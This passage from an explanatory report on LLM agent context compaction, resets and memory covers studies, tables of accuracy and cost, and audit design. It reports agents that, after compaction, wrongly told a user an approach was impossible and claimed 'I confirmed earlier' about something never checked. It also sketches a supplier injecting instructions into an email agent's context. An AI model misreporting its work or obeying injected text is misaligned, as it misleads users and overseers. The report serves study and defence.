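| Summary and retrieved passages | 86.2 | 26.63 | 47.5 | 111.39 |
| KVMEM | 85.6 | 0.48 | 60.9 | 0.38 |

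With only a summary, the model lost nearly half its accuracy on the first test and almost three quarters on the second, where it did worse than with the most recent text alone. Searching the old record for relevant passages recovered nearly all of that loss on the first test and most of it on the second. The tests were designed to require old details, so they probably overstate the loss in ordinary work, while the coding benchmarks probably understate it.

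Restarts cause delays that accuracy scores don't measure. As a model reads text, it produces intermediate results that a server can store and reuse on the next call. A new context makes most of these results useless, so after writing the summary, the model has to process the new text from scratch. On AgentLongBench histories of a million tokens, preparing a summary took more than six minutes. A working agent would use each summary for many later steps, so the delay per step would be much smaller.

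KVMEM avoids most of this delay by moving the stored results to ordinary memory or disk and loading the relevant parts when the agent needs them. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, it raised the success rate of the newer Qwen3.8-27B from 43.8% with compaction to 48.4%. The gap is probably smaller there because much of a coding agent's progress is in its files. For safety, though, KVMEM is close to the opposite of a reset, because it would keep the supplier's injected line and could bring it back whenever it seemed relevant.

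### Forgetting what didn't work

Records of failed attempts can be worth keeping, even though they seem like obvious things to delete. If the email agent has searched three folders for a missing contract and found nothing, the search results are clutter, but a record of which folders it searched is still useful.

In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) paused agents after some failed attempts at planning tasks, such as choosing courses or arranging travel. They then continued each run in three ways: keeping the record of the failures, replacing it with a short summary, or deleting it. Everything else was the same at the start of each continuation. The table gives the percentage of continuations that succeeded.

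| Model | Record kept | Record summarized | Record deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3 | 81.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5 | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

Summarizing or deleting the record lowered the success rate for every model and often didn't save money either. Among continuations that succeeded both with and without the change, summarizing used more tokens on four of the five models, and deletion used more on three. This is because an agent that has forgotten a dead end may explore it again. The comparison somewhat favours keeping the record, since the researchers chose tasks that the agents had already completed once with their full history.

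The effect of forgetting the same information also changed during a task. In one course-planning run, an agent had checked six courses that didn't fit a slot. At step 15, it succeeded in all five attempts when it kept the record of those checks, and in none when the record was summarized or deleted. At step 27, the same summary did no harm and saved 8% of the tokens, while deleting the record more than tripled the cost. A fixed rule, such as clearing anything more than 20 steps old, can't account for this change.

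Chen and colleagues trained a system to predict when changing the record would be safe. On Hunyuan-A13B, it changed the record at 43% of decision points without lowering the success rate, but reduced token use by only 2.1%.

### Reopening a settled question

An agent can also lose track of what it had decided. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which Qwen3.8-27B was trying to fix a problem where text copied from a terminal came out with unwanted line breaks and spaces. The agent worked out how to intercept the program's own copy function and chose that approach, but the harness compacted the context before it had written any code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

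The researchers restarted the session many times from just before compaction, changing only how the harness shortened the history. They counted how often the agent carried out its original plan.

| What the new context contained | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|
| The whole history, with no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| All visible messages from the user and the agent, word for word | 24 of 35 |
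| A digest of early requests, with the most recent stretch in more detail | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

The uncompacted agents sometimes had the same doubts about the plan but resolved them, usually within a step or two. After compaction, the doubts came back without the reasoning that had settled them. The summaries made this worse, since 26 of the 35 included an unqualified claim that the approach couldn't work. Some agents then treated that claim as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Terra, none of the 20 runs with a summary kept to the plan, compared with 14 of 20 under a version of the word-for-word method.

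Compaction made these agents too cautious about changing the program's internals, but it made agents too bold in the experiments where summaries dropped a prohibition. The effect seems to depend on whether the summary loses a reason to act or a reason to hold back, so a developer can't rely on compaction to make an agent more careful.

Keeping the agent's own words probably helped because they showed what it had been planning to do. Agents that reread the relevant code with the plan already in mind followed it in 86% of runs, compared with 44% for agents that reread the code without the plan in mind. This conflicts with the earlier finding that removing a model's replies can stop it from repeating its mistakes. Keeping the agent's words preserves its bad decisions as well as its good ones. The word-for-word method also drops tool results, so in the email agent's case it would remove the supplier's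 message but keep anything the agent had written about it.

Telling the agent what was missing also helped. The word-for-word method included a tool for searching the old history and a note explaining what the harness had removed. With the note, 8 of the agents' 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without it. The note's effect on how often agents kept to the plan was too small for the test to detect. Still, the difference in searching may explain why the saved history in the benchmark study brought no improvement, since an agent that doesn't know what it has lost has little reason to look for it.

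The researchers chose this single case because compaction had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. They also designed the word-for-word method themselves. However, they registered their hypotheses in advance, and the scorers did not know which method each run had used.

### When a shorter context helps

These losses have to be weighed against the gains. In the experiments described earlier, ERGO's resets, separate contexts for subtasks and the removal of old replies all improved performance on some kinds of work. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%.

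Resets save tokens because an agent rereads its context at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,500 tokens, the agent reads about 7.6 million tokens in total. If the harness resets it every 25 steps and carries over a 2,000-token summary, it reads about 2.1 million, plus the tokens used to write three summaries. Providers charge less for text their servers have processed recently, which narrows the difference in price. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* that, at the prices they used, replacing old text with a summary saves money when the text is more than ten times as long as the summary. For their search agents, the replaced text was 20 to 80 times as long.

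Li and colleagues compared several ways of shortening the context on difficult web-research questions. Their own method, SelfCompact, lets the agent choose when to shorten it. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to check its progress against a short list of conditions and to quote evidence for its answer. The model should shorten the context if it has just finished part of the task, and carry on if it is midway through a line of reasoning or stuck. The other methods shortened the context whenever it reached 30% of the window. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the cost per question.

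| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6 ($0.13) | 54.6 ($0.19) | 48.9 ($0.25) |
| Delete everything | 38.2 ($0.03) | 57.5 ($0.04) | 52.1 ($0.09) |
| Keep the last three turns | 41.2 ($0.04) | 59.6 ($0.06) | 55.4 ($0.10) |
| Summarize at the threshold | 41.5 ($0.05) | 59.3 ($0.06) | 54.7 ($0.14) |
| SelfCompact | 46.4 ($0.07) | 63.9 ($0.08) | 59.2 ($0.13) |

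The second row is the most relevant to safety because deleting the whole history is close to a full reset. Doing so gave slightly better answers than keeping the history and cost roughly a fifth to just over a third as much. For this kind of work, a developer could get the protection of a full reset while saving money.

That result may not carry over to other kinds of work. A research question stays the same after a reset, and a search agent can start its search again without upsetting anybody, but the email agent has commitments and unfinished tasks. Part of the gain may come from having more room to work, because an agent without compaction had to stop when its window was full.

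Timing explains some of the difference between SelfCompact and the fixed threshold. On competition maths problems, Li and colleagues tracked how a small Qwen model's answer changed each time it summarized on a fixed schedule. The answer went from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times (40.4% of these changes). If the harness could have skipped the summary whenever the current answer was correct, accuracy would have risen from 41.4% to 52.9%. SelfCompact reached 45.5%.

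The list of conditions was essential. Without it, GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any point, and its average score was 41.0%, no better than with the fixed threshold. The study covered only open-weight models, and stronger models may be better at timing compaction without the list.

Letting an agent choose its own resets is a weaker safeguard than having the harness impose them. The supplier's messages are in the agent's context when it decides whether to reset, and if they have persuaded the agent, it may see no reason to clear them. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, but not resistance to manipulation. A developer could let the agent compact early at a convenient moment and still have the harness force a reset at a fixed limit.

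### Inconsistency for the people who deal with an agent

Even when an agent finishes its tasks, frequent resets can make it frustrating to work with. Woolford and Suzuki collected user complaints that coding agents redid finished work after compaction, went back to approaches the user had rejected, or acted on plans the user had not yet approved. These reports come from bug trackers and blogs, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

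The mildest problem is repeated questions. An email agent that resets every night may ask the manager five times in a week which folder the delivery notes belong in. This wastes the manager's time and can also weaken a safeguard, because a manager who is tired of answering is more likely to say "no need to check with me", and the agent may apply that permission to payments as well.

Forgotten commitments affect people outside the firm. If the agent promises a customer on Tuesday that a refund will arrive by Friday, the customer will remember the promise even if the harness clears the agent's context that night. The promise is still in the sent-mail folder, but the agent will find it only if it looks. To prevent this, the harness can keep a list of promises, with dates and recipients, outside the context and load the ones that are due. The harness should fill the list from mail the agent has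 sent, so that a supplier can't add a promise by claiming that one exists.

Resets can also lead to contradictory decisions when nothing has gone wrong with the summary. Suppose the agent would approve a certain borderline refund 70% of the time. If two customers with identical cases write on either side of a full reset, the agent decides each case independently, and the chance that they get different answers is

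2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

In one continuous session, the first decision would still be in the context when the second request arrived, and the agent would probably repeat it. This makes the agent more consistent, but it repeats bad decisions as readily as good ones. A firm that wants both fresh contexts and equal treatment needs to put a refund policy that covers the case in the agent's standing instructions.

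The coding sessions show that preferences about how to work are among the easiest things to lose. Many of these losses do no harm. Salle and colleagues followed up 48 dropped instructions and found that 24 never became relevant again. But users can't tell which instructions will matter later, so a careful user has to repeat them all after each compaction or check the agent's work for signs that it has forgotten something.

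### Evidence for a later audit

If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice on Friday, the firm will want to know why. The harness can store the full transcript, so a reset doesn't have to destroy the evidence. A week of the email agent's work, at 750,000 tokens, is only about three megabytes of text.

The transcript alone can mislead an auditor, however. If Thursday's summary left out Wednesday's instruction to delete nothing unchecked, the agent didn't have that rule on Friday, even though the transcript contains it. An auditor needs to know exactly what was in the context when the agent acted, so the harness has to store every summary and loaded note, with the time each took effect. A developer who uses OpenAI's encrypted compaction can't read the compacted part of this record.

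The reasons for a decision may be missing too. In the case Woolford and Suzuki studied, the agent stated its plan only in its reasoning, which many companies hide or show only in summary. A record without that reasoning would show the agent searching the code but not what it then decided. Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable, since it may confidently repeat a summary's mistake as something it had checked.

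Even complete logs take work to interpret. Salle and colleagues tried to find the exact point at which agents first broke a rule in each of 96 runs, but could not locate the evidence in the log for 16 of them. Auditing would be easier if the harness recorded each payment or deletion separately, along with the request that led to it and the instructions in force at the time.
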